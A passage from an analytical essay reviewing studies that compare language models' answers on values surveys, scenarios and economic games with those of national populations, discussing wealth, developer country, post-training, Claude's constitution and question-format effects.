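In the same paper, GPT's similarity to a nation correlated at .85 with both the nation's score on the UN's Human Development Index and the logarithm of its income per person. Both correlations are stronger than the one with cultural distance, so wealth may matter more than being Western.

*Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 47 World Values Survey questions, 64 countries and territories, and GPT-3.5 Instruct. The researchers chose this old model because newer ones refused more often and put nearly all their probability on one option. The model answered once as an average person in an unnamed country and once as an average person in each named country. The researchers measured the distance between the model's answer distribution and each population's, then used all five parts of WEIRD together to predict this distance.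 A negative slope for a characteristic means the model is closer to countries that score higher on it.

| Characteristic | Measure | Slope | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | A yes-or-no classification by the political scientist Samuel Huntington | −0.32 | .047 |
| Educated | Average years of schooling | −0.12 | .355 |
| Industrialized | A UN index of industrial performance | 0.01 | .908 |
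| Rich | National income per person | −0.47 | .004 |
| Democratic | Freedom House's rating of political rights | −0.13 | .185 |

"Rich" has the largest slope, and Qi and colleagues call it the strongest predictor. They also report that the model represented some non-Western populations, including East Asia and Russia, relatively well. But whether "Rich" ranks above "Western" depends on how we compare income with a yes-or-no variable. They coded non-Western countries as −1 and Western ones as 1, so switching between the two changes the prediction by twice the slope, or 0.64. A rise of one standard deviation in income changes it by 0.47. The safer conclusion is that wealth matters even among countries that are equally Western, and that researchers who use Japan or South Korea as their only non-Western comparison will underestimate how badly models represent poor countries.

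The study also looked for a link to training data, using internet statistics in place of the missing records. If the amount of text drives the result, a model should be closer to countries with more internet users, but the number of users did not correlate with closeness. The share of the population online also did not explain the effects of wealth or of being Western. A rating of internet freedom explained about a quarter of the effect of wealth and a third of the effect of being Western. This only weakly supports the training-data explanation, because people in countries with a free internet may also hold more liberal values, and a model with liberal answers would be closer to them whatever its training data.

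Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) used the same five characteristics in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* but reached a different ranking. Of the five models they tested, GPT-3.5 was the closest to WEIRD countries, especially on the Western and Democratic dimensions. BLOOM, built to be multilingual, was the furthest, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell in between. This ranking is consistent with training text determining a model's values, but the models also differ in developer and post-training. The less WEIRD models were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights charters, for example by agreeing that a husband should always know where his wife is. A developer who wants a less WEIRD model may therefore have to decide which local views the model should not repeat.

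### Newer models and DeepSeek's American answers

Most newer models still resemble rich Western countries, but not always the same ones. The 11-language study found similar patterns in all ten of its models regardless of origin, and the ten models in the 2026 European comparison agreed most with Swedes. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models and compared the results with those for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. With no country named, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were nearest to the United States. Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, and the older GPT-4 were nearest to Iran. Mistral Large, from a French company, did not closely match any of the six countries, including France.

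*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), by the same researchers, compared six models from OpenAI and DeepSeek with only two countries, the United States and China. Each prompt was in English or Chinese and named the United States, China or no country. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under all six conditions. Of the 36 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-4.1 prompted in Chinese with no country named was close enough to China to count as a strong match. GPT-4 was closer to China than to the United States when prompted in English with no country named. In this study, the country where a developer had its headquarters was a poor predictor of its models' answers, for both American and Chinese companies.

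How much weight these distances can bear depends on the scoring. Hofstede's score for individualism, for example, is

$$35(m_{04} - m_{01}) + 35(m_{09} - m_{06}) + C$$

where $m_{04}$ is the average answer to question 4, and so on. Luther and Brown add up the gaps between a model and a country on all six dimensions, and call the match strong if the average gap is 15 points or less. A change of half a point in the average answer to a single question moves the individualism score by 17.5.

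The constant $C$ is a bigger problem. Luther and Brown chose it so that the scores of all the models they tested would centre on 50. If every model were 30 points more individualist than Americans, the constant would cancel the difference and the models would appear to match Americans. A model's position relative to the other models tested is therefore more reliable than its distance from any country. Five models appear in both papers with English prompts that named no country. The table gives the distances from the United States for three of them.

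| Model | Distance in the two-country paper | Distance in the six-country paper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.3 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 87.1 |

All three stay nearer to the United States than to China, so that finding is more reliable than the exact distances. Luther and Brown conclude that a model's answers reflect its training data rather than its country of origin. Their results support only the claim about country of origin, because the two had no information about the training data. Inferring training data from answers would also imply that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 learned mainly from Iranians.

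### Studies that find differences by developer's country

Buyl and colleagues found the opposite pattern on a very different task. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" that gave no hint that values were being measured. In a new conversation, the same model read the description and rated its writer's opinion of the person, from very negative to very positive. They repeated this in whichever of Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish each model supported, and averaged the ratings over 61 tags for political positions.

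Western models were more favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, while Russian models were more favourable to people with positive views of Russia or the Soviet Union. The sharpest contrast was between Chinese companies' models answering in Chinese and American companies' models answering in English. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

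That contrast changes the language and the developer together, so it can't separate their effects. The regional averages have a milder version of this problem, since each depends on which languages the region's models support. The cleanest comparisons are between models from the same country answering in the same language, and even these models differed. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive values than xAI's Grok was. In Chinese, Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's was, which Buyl and colleagues attribute to Baidu's focus on the domestic market. The labels "American" and "Chinese" therefore hide differences between companies, even though they also describe differences between countries.

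Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire to ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek R1. He assumed that DeepSeek was trained mainly on Chinese text, and predicted that it would score higher than the other two on concern for other people's welfare and lower on power and achievement. He found no clear difference on welfare. DeepSeek scored lower on power and achievement, but the size of the effect is very uncertain (−2.08, with a 95 percent interval from −5.28 to −0.10).

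DeepSeek's explanations suggest a reason for the difference that has little to do with Chinese culture. Asked whether it resembled someone who wants to impress others, it replied that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also replied that it had no personal desire to impress, but it chose "a little like me" on the grounds that its users and developers evaluate its performance. Some of the difference therefore comes from how each model handles a question meant for a person. The sample also includes only one Chinese model, so we can't tell whether a trait is Chinese or specific to DeepSeek.

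### Whether different tasks explain the conflict

| Study | What the model had to do | DeepSeek versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luther and Brown | Say what the average person thinks about work, leisure and authority | V3, V3.1 | Nearer to Americans than to Chinese |
| Buyl and colleagues | Describe political figures | V2.5 | Chinese models as a group differ from American ones |
| Segerer | Say how much it resembles a described person | R1 | Lower on power and achievement than two American models |

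These results can all be true. Luther and Brown reworded the questions to ask about "the average person" so that the models would answer, and a reply from DeepSeek that an AI has no ambitions would hardly fit those questions. A company in China also has obvious reasons to control what its model says about Hong Kong activists, but hardly any to control how important the model rates free time. On this account, the developer's country matters most on subjects where the developer's government or customers would object to certain answers.

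None of these studies tested that account directly, and they used different versions of DeepSeek as well as different tasks. A researcher could test it by giving one version all three tasks in both Chinese and English, alongside an American model. If the two models differ on political figures but match on leisure in both languages, the subject explains the conflict. If DeepSeek V2.5 differs from the American model on everything and V3.1 on nothing, a change in how DeepSeek makes its models explains it.

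### The amount of text in a language

Another way to test the effect of training text is to compare languages that have a lot of text online with languages that have little. Kazemi and colleagues did this for 21 country-language pairs, mostly choosing languages spoken mainly in one country, such as Amharic, Burmese and German. They put 94 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo in each language and told the models to answer as a citizen of the country. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the national average by at least half of that average.

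A language's share of the world's websites accounted for 72 percent of the variation between pairs for GPT-4-turbo and 44 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high in the languages with the least text as in those with the most. The drop from 72 to 44 percent is only partly an improvement, because GPT-4o made more errors than GPT-4-turbo in some languages with plenty of text, especially American English.

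The error count treats countries unequally. If the national average is 2 on a ten-point scale, an answer of 3 is an error, but if the average is 8, an answer of 5 is not. Languages with many websites tend to belong to rich countries, so the result may partly repeat the finding about wealth. Because every prompt named the country, the result may not hold for prompts that don't.

### What post-training changes

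Training on Western text is not evidence that a model has Western values if post-training replaces the values it learned from that text. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied post-training in four pretrained models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during post-training, and used GPT-4o to classify each reply as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the issue.

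The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate example replies. It changed the models' opinions quickly, in a direction that depended on the examples. When the researchers trained the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. When they used Alpaca instead, a set of computer-generated instructions and replies, the probability of a neutral reply barely changed and support for immigration rose by 0.15. The pretraining text was the same both times, so it can't explain the difference.

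WildChat's neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of its replies. A model's training data can therefore come partly from another model, and a Chinese or French developer who uses such conversations adopts some of an American company's choices. This could help explain why models from different countries resemble one another, although the study doesn't show that DeepSeek or Mistral used this kind of data.

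In the next stage, preference optimization, a model learns from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues found that this rarely changed the models' values much, because the two replies in standard datasets usually express similar opinions. As an exception, one training method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. When the researchers built pairs of replies that expressed clearly different values, preference optimization could reshape the models' opinions.

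These experiments show that a modest amount of post-training can override what a small model learned earlier. The researchers left the question of how much pretraining contributes for future work, and they did not compare the models with any national population. A move from supporting immigration to neutrality could bring a model closer to one country and further from another. Post-training can also change how closely a model matches social groups, as shown by the earlier example of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the pretrained davinci.

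### Claude and its constitution

Claude is a useful case because Anthropic has published its constitution, so at least one of the seven facts can be inspected. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 about 55 World Values Survey items on which countries disagree strongly, five times each. Across the 52 items it answered at least once, its answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (.861), the Netherlands (.846) and New Zealand (.844). The United States came 14th, at .769. The intervals for Germany and the United States overlap, so the exact order is uncertain, but the correlations for Pakistan (.289) and Libya (.284) are clearly much lower.

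On 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 national averages. For example, it always rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10, the maximum, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds, but this compares one model's answers with averages over many people. A country can average 10 only if every respondent answers 10. Many individual Danes would presumably also fall outside the range of national averages on many of the same items. Claude is unusual in giving the same answer on every run for 40 of the 47 items.

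The constitution could be the cause. Its principles include choosing the response that most supports equality or is least discriminatory, and a model that applied these to a ten-point scale would choose the end of the scale. Claude also rarely changed the substance of its advice when users said which of 12 countries they were writing from, which suggests that its values are stable.

Pourdavood tried two checks, but neither isolates the constitution's effect. Removing the standing instruction to complete a survey raised refusals from 14.9 to 44.4 percent of responses and left the remaining answers nearly unchanged, so that instruction didn't create the values. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave very similar answers (correlation .956), but two models from one company may share pretraining text and raters as well as a constitution. He acknowledges that he can't separate these influences. If models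 from companies that don't use a constitution gave equally extreme answers on the same items, the constitution would be a less likely explanation.

Anthropic's constitution has no single origin. The company's staff chose the principles, but some of them draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The label "American" describes where the constitution's editors work, but the answers it may have produced look more German or Dutch.

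### An experiment that would isolate data origin

Isolating the effect of the training text requires varying it while holding everything else constant. *MAPLE* comes closest to this. Mukherjee and colleagues trained separate models on English-language news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe, using the same design and 41.9 billion tokens for each. Every model predicted new articles from its own continent better than articles from the others. Since all the articles were in English, the difference must come from something else in them, such as their places, people, topics or opinions. The tests covered text prediction and local facts, such as which agency publishes the census, but not values.

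The same design could be extended to values in five steps.

1. Pretrain models on English text by Americans, Indians and Nigerians, matching the amount, the mix of news, fiction and forums, and the topics. Without matched topics, a model trained on Indian text might differ only because it has read more about cricket. A further model trained on Hindi text by Indians would show what language adds.
2. Measure the opinions in each body of text and compare them with surveys, to check that Indian text expresses what Indians say.
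3. Question every model before post-training, using the probabilities that it gives to different answers, since it can't yet follow instructions reliably.
4. Give every model the same basic training in following instructions, then split the copies between American and Indian raters.
5. Ask each finished model the survey questions without naming a country, and repeat the whole process several times, because two training runs with the same recipe can give different results.

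*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) offers a template for the post-training. Its researchers first train each pretrained model to follow instructions, using examples meant to be neutral about values, and then train separate copies on 49 values, with 4,000 preference pairs for each value. A researcher could replace the 49 values with preferences from different countries, but she should check the supposedly neutral examples first, because WildChat and Alpaca strongly moved the models' opinions.

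Suppose that Americans average 5 and Indians average 8 on a ten-point question about duty to one's parents, and that the finished models answer as follows (all numbers are invented).

| | American raters | Indian raters |
|---|---|---|
| American text | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Indian text | 5.8 | 7.4 |

Replacing American text with Indian text raises the answer by 0.6, and replacing American raters with Indian ones raises it by 1.6. The answers of a model trained on American text and rated by Indians would then be closer to Indians' answers than to Americans', so the label "trained on Western text" would be accurate but misleading about which population the model resembles.

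The main obstacle is model size. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether models trained on text from all four continents could adjust an answer to the country in question, their best model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did so for 8 percent of the pairs of countries, and their best with 3 billion did so for 24 percent. Models this small may be too weak to show stable values, and larger ones cost far more to train from scratch. A cheaper version would continue training one publicly released pretrained model on text from different countries. That would measure the effect of adding Indian or Nigerian text to a model whose original training text is unknown.

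## Checking the result across value domains and question formats

Most of the comparisons so far produce one number for each country, such as a distance or a correlation calculated over every survey question. But surveys cover several value domains, or subject areas, such as religion, work and trust. A model can resemble one population on religion and another on work, and a single score can hide both resemblances.

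### An average that fits neither domain

In this invented example, a researcher scores a model and three countries from 1 to 10 on how important they consider religion and work.

| | Religion | Work | Average distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | 8 | |
| Country A | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Country B | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Country C | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Country A matches the model exactly on religion, and country B matches it exactly on work. Country C has the smallest average distance from the model, so a researcher who reports only the average will name C, even though it is not the nearest country in either domain. C is a fair answer if she wants the population that differs least from the model overall, but the wrong one if she wants to know whose views on religion the model shares.

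The result also depends on how many questions the survey has on each domain. If there are three questions on religion for every one on work, and she weights all questions equally, A's average distance falls to 1.5 and A becomes the nearest population. Averaging the answers before measuring the distance is even worse. The model's two scores average 5. A country with 8 on religion and 2 on work also averages 5, so it would look like a perfect match despite being six points away from the model in both domains.

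Differences between domains are large. In the ten-country study that used cultural consensus theory, the models' consensus answers matched people's on at least 80 percent of the religion questions but on fewer than half of the science questions. In the Ghent study, country explained much less of people's agreement with several models when the researchers used only Schwartz's abstract items.

A researcher can find the nearest population separately for each domain, but a distance calculated from five questions is noisier than one calculated from fifty, so some of the disagreement between domains will be due to chance. To check for this, the researcher can repeatedly draw random sets of questions from within a domain and see how often the nearest population changes.

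### Twenty models in four roles

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep their positions when the topic and the task change. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to help write 224 scenarios, each offering two defensible options. Half set sacred against secular values, and half set obedience against emancipative values such as autonomy and equality. These contrasts are versions of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. A model's score on each axis, from 0 to 1, is the share of answers in which it chooses the secular or emancipative option.

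The scenarios cover seven themes, including family, work and science, and put the model in four roles. Suppose a woman wants to leave her family's business. The model might advise her, act as her agent, make the choice for her, or judge what someone else did in her position. Every theme appears in every role, so the researchers can separate the effect of theme from the effect of role.

Twenty models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several from Russian developers, answered each scenario in English at least 30 times. Eleven also answered the scenarios in Russian translation. Two of the Russian models, Alice AI and YandexGPT, gave identical answers, so the study covers 19 distinct models.

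To measure how well the ranking of the models held up, the researchers used Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). With $n$ models that each receive a rank in $m$ conditions, and no ties, it is

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

Here $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks, and $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums. In this invented example, three models receive a rank in each of three roles.

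| | Adviser | Agent | Judge | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Model Y | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Model Z | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The sums average 6, so $S$ is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, and *W* is 96/216, or 0.44. This is only 0.11 above the average *W* for random rankings, which is 1/*m*, or 0.33 here. That average is higher when there are fewer conditions, so the same *W* is then weaker evidence of agreement.

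The next table gives Didenko and colleagues' results. The last column shows the value that random rankings would exceed only 5 percent of the time.

| What changed | Conditions | *W*, emancipative axis | *W*, secular axis | Chance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Language | 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

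Every result is above the threshold, and Didenko and colleagues conclude that the models broadly keep their rank order. The order is most stable at the top and bottom of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. But on the emancipative axis, T-Lite, a Russian model, ranked 19th in one role and 4th in another, and other models in the middle also moved by 9 to 14 places.

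On the secular axis, a *W* of 0.51 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.35 between the rankings in any two roles. The correlation is low partly because each role has its own scenarios. The researchers estimated that even a perfectly stable set of models would reach only 0.56.

Each scenario presented its options in only one order, which may also have made the rankings look steadier than they are. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios whose options the researchers could classify automatically. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role and theme, whatever its values. Didenko and colleagues say that a pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but the pilot's surviving records don't give the number of scenarios or the size of the effect.

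### Why stable ranks do not locate a model

The models' scores varied much more than their ranks suggest. On average, the models chose the secular or emancipative option 57 percent of the time when acting as an agent and 80 percent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, a difference of 22 percent of the scale. The averages for the themes ranged from 55 percent for science to 76 percent for family, a difference of 21 percent of the scale.

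Such shifts can leave the order of the models unchanged, but they may change which country a model is closest to. If every model's score rises by 0.22, their order stays the same, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still gives more emancipative answers than GPT-5. But suppose people in country A would choose the secular or emancipative option 60 percent of the time, and people in country B 78 percent. A model with the average scores above is nearer to A when it acts as an agent and nearer to B when it judges. All twenty models could switch from A to B in this way while *W* remained 1.

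This example assumes that people's answers stay the same in every role, but people may also judge others more liberally than they act themselves. If their answers rose by 0.22 as well, the model's distance from each country would not change. So a researcher who wants to place a model near a country needs either model scores that are stable across roles and themes, or human answers collected in the same roles and on the same themes.

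Didenko and colleagues collected no human answers and declined to put the models on a map of countries. They point out that their scores are shares of answers, while a country's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map comes from a factor analysis of survey questions, so the two measures are in different units.

Some models would be easier to locate than others. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by only 0.07 between roles, while the score of GigaChat 2 Max, from a Russian developer, varied by 0.46. Switching from English to Russian had a much smaller effect than changing the role. It moved the eleven models' scores by an average of 0.03 on the emancipative axis and 0.04 on the secular one, and no model's shift remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

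Language mattered much more in an earlier study by the same team, in which one model's answers in different languages often differed more than different models' answers in the same language. That study used short questions based on Hofstede's dimensions. Didenko and colleagues suspect that detailed scenarios reduce the effect of language, but the two studies also used different models and a different theory of values, so this remains a guess.

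### Declared values and chosen actions

Questionnaire items describe values in general terms. For example, one of the Schwartz items that Segerer used describes a man who likes to plan and choose his own activities. Scenarios instead require a decision, such as whether to accept a secure job that leaves little freedom. A person or a model can favor independence on the questionnaire and still choose the secure job.

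Huang, Qin and colleagues compared the two formats in *Knowing But Not Doing* (January 2026). They collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote one possible action for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers sorted these actions into 15,000 four-option questions. Ten models answered these questions and Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. Forty-seven Americans also answered the questionnaire, along with a little over 100 of the scenario questions each.

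This gave every model and person two profiles of ten values, one of questionnaire scores and one of how often they chose the action that expressed each value. The two profiles correlated at only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values in a profile, the difference is too small to interpret, but both correlations are low enough that the population nearest a model on a questionnaire could easily differ from the one nearest it on scenarios.

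When the researchers named a value and asked four of the models to pick the action that best expressed it, the models were right 88.7 percent of the time, so the low correlation does not seem to come from a failure to understand the values. A more likely cause is that the choice of action depends on more than values. If the action written to express power is usually bad advice, people and models will avoid it even if they care about power.

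All ten models, five American and five Chinese, made almost the same choices in the scenarios, and their profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00. Correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues present this as a contrast between uniform models and varied humans, but chance alone would make the human profiles differ more, because each summarizes only about 107 answers, while most of the models' profiles summarize 75,000. The averages for the two groups correlated at 0.99 in the scenarios and 0.91 on the questionnaire.

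This is a strong resemblance to Americans, but it doesn't show that Americans are the nearest population, because nobody from another country took part. A correlation also doesn't reflect how high the scores are. Huang and colleagues found that models and people ranked the values similarly but their scores differed in size, which is the same problem as in *GYROval*.

### Ratings, choices and written answers

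Didenko and colleagues justify using a single question format partly by citing a near-zero correlation between models' questionnaire answers and their written ones. The figure comes from Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, who tested 35 configurations of openly downloadable models on 5,144 situations from four existing datasets. The models responded to each situation in three formats:

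- They rated each proposed response separately, according to how similar it was to their own thoughts.
- They chose between two responses, seeing each pair in both orders.
- They wrote their own answer without seeing any options.

The models also answered Schwartz's questionnaire. The researchers then ranked the ten values for each model in each format and correlated the rankings.

| Formats compared | Same situations? | Models | Median correlation |
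|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and choice | Yes | 17 | 0.73 |
| Choice and written answer | Yes | 23 | 0.50 |
| Rating and written answer | Yes | 18 | 0.44 |
| Questionnaire and written answer | No | 14 | 0.0367 |

Didenko and colleagues cite the last figure, which is the median of 14 results ranging from −0.18 to 0.46. Chetvergov and colleagues say they expected a weak relationship, because the questionnaire and the written answers differ in content as well as format. When models rated responses and wrote answers about the same situations, the correlation was 0.44. The near-zero median is therefore good evidence against using a questionnaire to measure what a model writes in unrelated situations, but much weaker evidence that changing the format alone greatly alters the values a model expresses.

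Universalism, which covers concern for all people and for nature, ranked second on the questionnaire but ninth in the written answers. It probably ranked low there because few of the situations raised it. The software that scored the written answers found universalism in only 4.5 percent of them, but almost always in a favourable form. The highest-ranking value also varied between the four datasets, with benevolence first in one, conformity in another, and security in the remaining two.

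Scoring written answers adds uncertainty. Chetvergov and colleagues' main scoring method found no value in almost half of the answers, while the other four found at least one in more than 96 percent. Three human annotators who read 200 of the answers agreed only moderately on which values the answers expressed. The result of comparing a model's written advice with a population's values therefore also depends on the scorer.

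The question format can change the result even when the situation stays the same. When GLM-4.7 rated five responses to a situation involving a divorce, it gave its highest rating to one about personal growth and building a support network. When it chose between two responses at a time, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended seeing a lawyer and making a plan.

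The models' answers were still partly consistent across question formats. Among the ten models that passed all the study's checks, the typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, counting ties as half. All 17 models with enough valid answers also preferred the answer they had written to the supplied ones, although its style or length could explain this.

Changing the order of the options affected the choices of all 18 models with enough data for the test. Some favoured the first option and others the second. *GYROval* used a fixed order, so it is now harder to rule out that the order affected its results.

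### The kind of text a model is writing

People often ask chatbots to write for them, and the views chatbots express can depend on the kind of text. In June 2026, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the models to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The models could reason in writing before choosing and saw the options in both orders.

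In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed between any two contexts, and they found a significant difference in 37 percent of tests. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was also 37 percent, compared with 10 percent when the researchers paraphrased the prompt and 5 percent when they changed the temperature. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent.

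Compared with their averages across all five contexts, all the models were more favourable to richer countries (the "Global North") when the prompt gave no context, and more favourable to the Global South when they wrote a video script. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model's answer to a question without context lies in the middle of its answers across contexts.

In the other experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as a life saved, a sum of money received or a nuclear war. The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the strength of the preferences did change. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. As in *GYROval*, the order was more stable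 than the amounts.

Trhlik and colleagues also compared nine models' emotional tone and personality traits in free writing. The rankings had an average *W* of 0.66, similar to the values in *GYROval*, but Trhlik and colleagues concluded that the rankings depended on context. Both conclusions are reasonable, because *W* alone doesn't show whether a change of rank matters. The nine models typically differed by only 0.3 percentage points, so tiny changes could reorder them, while the overall scores in *GYROval* were spread over 29 points.

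These experiments don't measure closeness to any population, so they can't show that context would change which population a model is closest to. They also can't distinguish a change in what the model favours from a change in what it predicts the user wants. A person, too, would write differently for a teacher than for Reddit. But the experiments give researchers good reason to test a model in the contexts where people will use it before applying a survey result to those contexts.

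### The human data that surveys and scenarios need

The best argument for survey questions is that the human answers already exist. A researcher can put a World Values Survey question to a model in its official wording and compare the reply with answers from representative samples in dozens of countries. No such data exist for a new scenario, however realistic.

The best argument against them is that models may not answer questionnaires the way people do. Didenko and colleagues summarize a 2026 study by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include reversed items. For example, someone who agrees that she keeps her desk tidy should disagree that she leaves things lying around. In people, scores on normal and reversed items were strongly negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82). In the models, the correlation was positive (0.61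 to 0.81), so models that agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. A general tendency to agree can make a model's answers more like one country's and less like another's without any difference in values.

Scenarios are closer to what users ask for, although a hypothetical choice still has no consequences for the chooser. They also seem less sensitive to wording. When Huang and colleagues used five versions of each prompt, the models' scores typically varied by 9.3 percent of their average on the questionnaire and by 2.5 percent in the scenarios. But even stable answers to a scenario can't show which population a model is closest to until people have answered it too.

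Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried to connect the two formats by turning ten World Values Survey topics into 600 scenarios. For instance, a question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. To check that the scenarios measured the same values, they asked 65 Vietnamese people to answer both the survey questions and matching scenarios. The answers were significantly related for six of the ten topics. The scenarios for the other four may still measure the same values, because a sample of 65 can easily miss a moderate relationship, but the researchers had no firm evidence that they do.

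Dang and colleagues then converted three small models' probabilities of choosing each option to the survey's scales and placed the models on the Inglehart-Welzel map. I don't think their human data support this step. A significant relationship shows that people who value religion more tend to choose differently in the scenario, but not that a 70 percent probability of choosing the secular option equals any particular answer on the survey's scale. To make that conversion, the researchers would need to know how often people at each point on the scale choose that option, and whether those rates are the same in Denmark, India and Mexico, which they also used as targets.

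The human data that a researcher needs therefore depend on the format.

| Format | Human data needed for a comparison with countries | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Survey question | Answers to the same wording from representative samples | Dozens of countries |
| Scenario | Choices by people in each country, with the same options, role and theme | Rare |
| Scenario scored on a survey scale | The same people's answers to both formats, in each country | Very rare |
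| Written answer | People's own written answers, scored in the same way as the model's | None in these studies |

ValuePortrait, one of the four datasets behind *STONIC*, partly covers the third row. According to Didenko and colleagues, 681 people rated its responses and also filled in a version of Schwartz's questionnaire, so the dataset links responses to the values of the people they appeal to. It doesn't provide national averages.

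Collecting the missing data would be possible but expensive. Huang and colleagues spent $1,303.40 on 55 Americans, who needed about two hours each. At that rate, 200 people in each of 30 countries would cost about $142,000. Recruitment websites also have too few members in many countries. A cheaper design would start with the survey. If the survey places a model nearest to Sweden, the researcher can give a few dozen scenarios to people in Sweden and in three or four comparison countries, including at least one that is far away on the survey. She should use several domains and roles and reverse the order of the options for half of the participants. She can extend the survey result to the kind of advice tested in the scenarios if Swedes are still the nearest group in most domains, but she should limit the claim to religion if they are nearest only there.

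## Comparing choices made under different incentives

A respondent gives up nothing by answering a survey question or picking an option in a scenario, but in an economic game each choice carries a payoff, so a generous player gives something up. Researchers have long used these games to compare societies, and they now give them to language models too. The comparison then depends on whether the payoffs are real, hypothetical or absent, and on how large they are.

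### Three games

In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Someone who cares only about money gives nothing, so a gift shows generosity or a sense of what others expect.

In the ultimatum game, the second player (the responder) can reject the proposed split, in which case neither player gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a rejection shows that she will give up money to turn down an unfair offer. A high offer is harder to interpret, because the proposer may be generous or may fear rejection.

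In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

The games suit comparisons between societies because the rules and the prediction for a purely selfish player are the same everywhere. Their results are also amounts and choices, so they avoid some of the problems of translating phrases like "never justifiable".

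### What people do with real and imaginary money

Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, using sums worth about a day's wage. Average offers ranged from 26 percent of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the Lamalera of Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation outside the family.

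The Global Preferences Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018, covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries. It measures patience, risk-taking, trust, altruism and reciprocity. Any sums of money in its questions are hypothetical. One question asks how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros, or a comparable local amount, the respondent would donate to a good cause. The researchers chose the questions because students' answers to them had predicted the choices those students made with real money.

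In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) describe the effects of stake size on people's choices as generally modest, mostly in the same direction within a game, and clearest when the stakes are large relative to income. They cite several studies, including a 2019 meta-analysis of dictator and ultimatum games by Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay.

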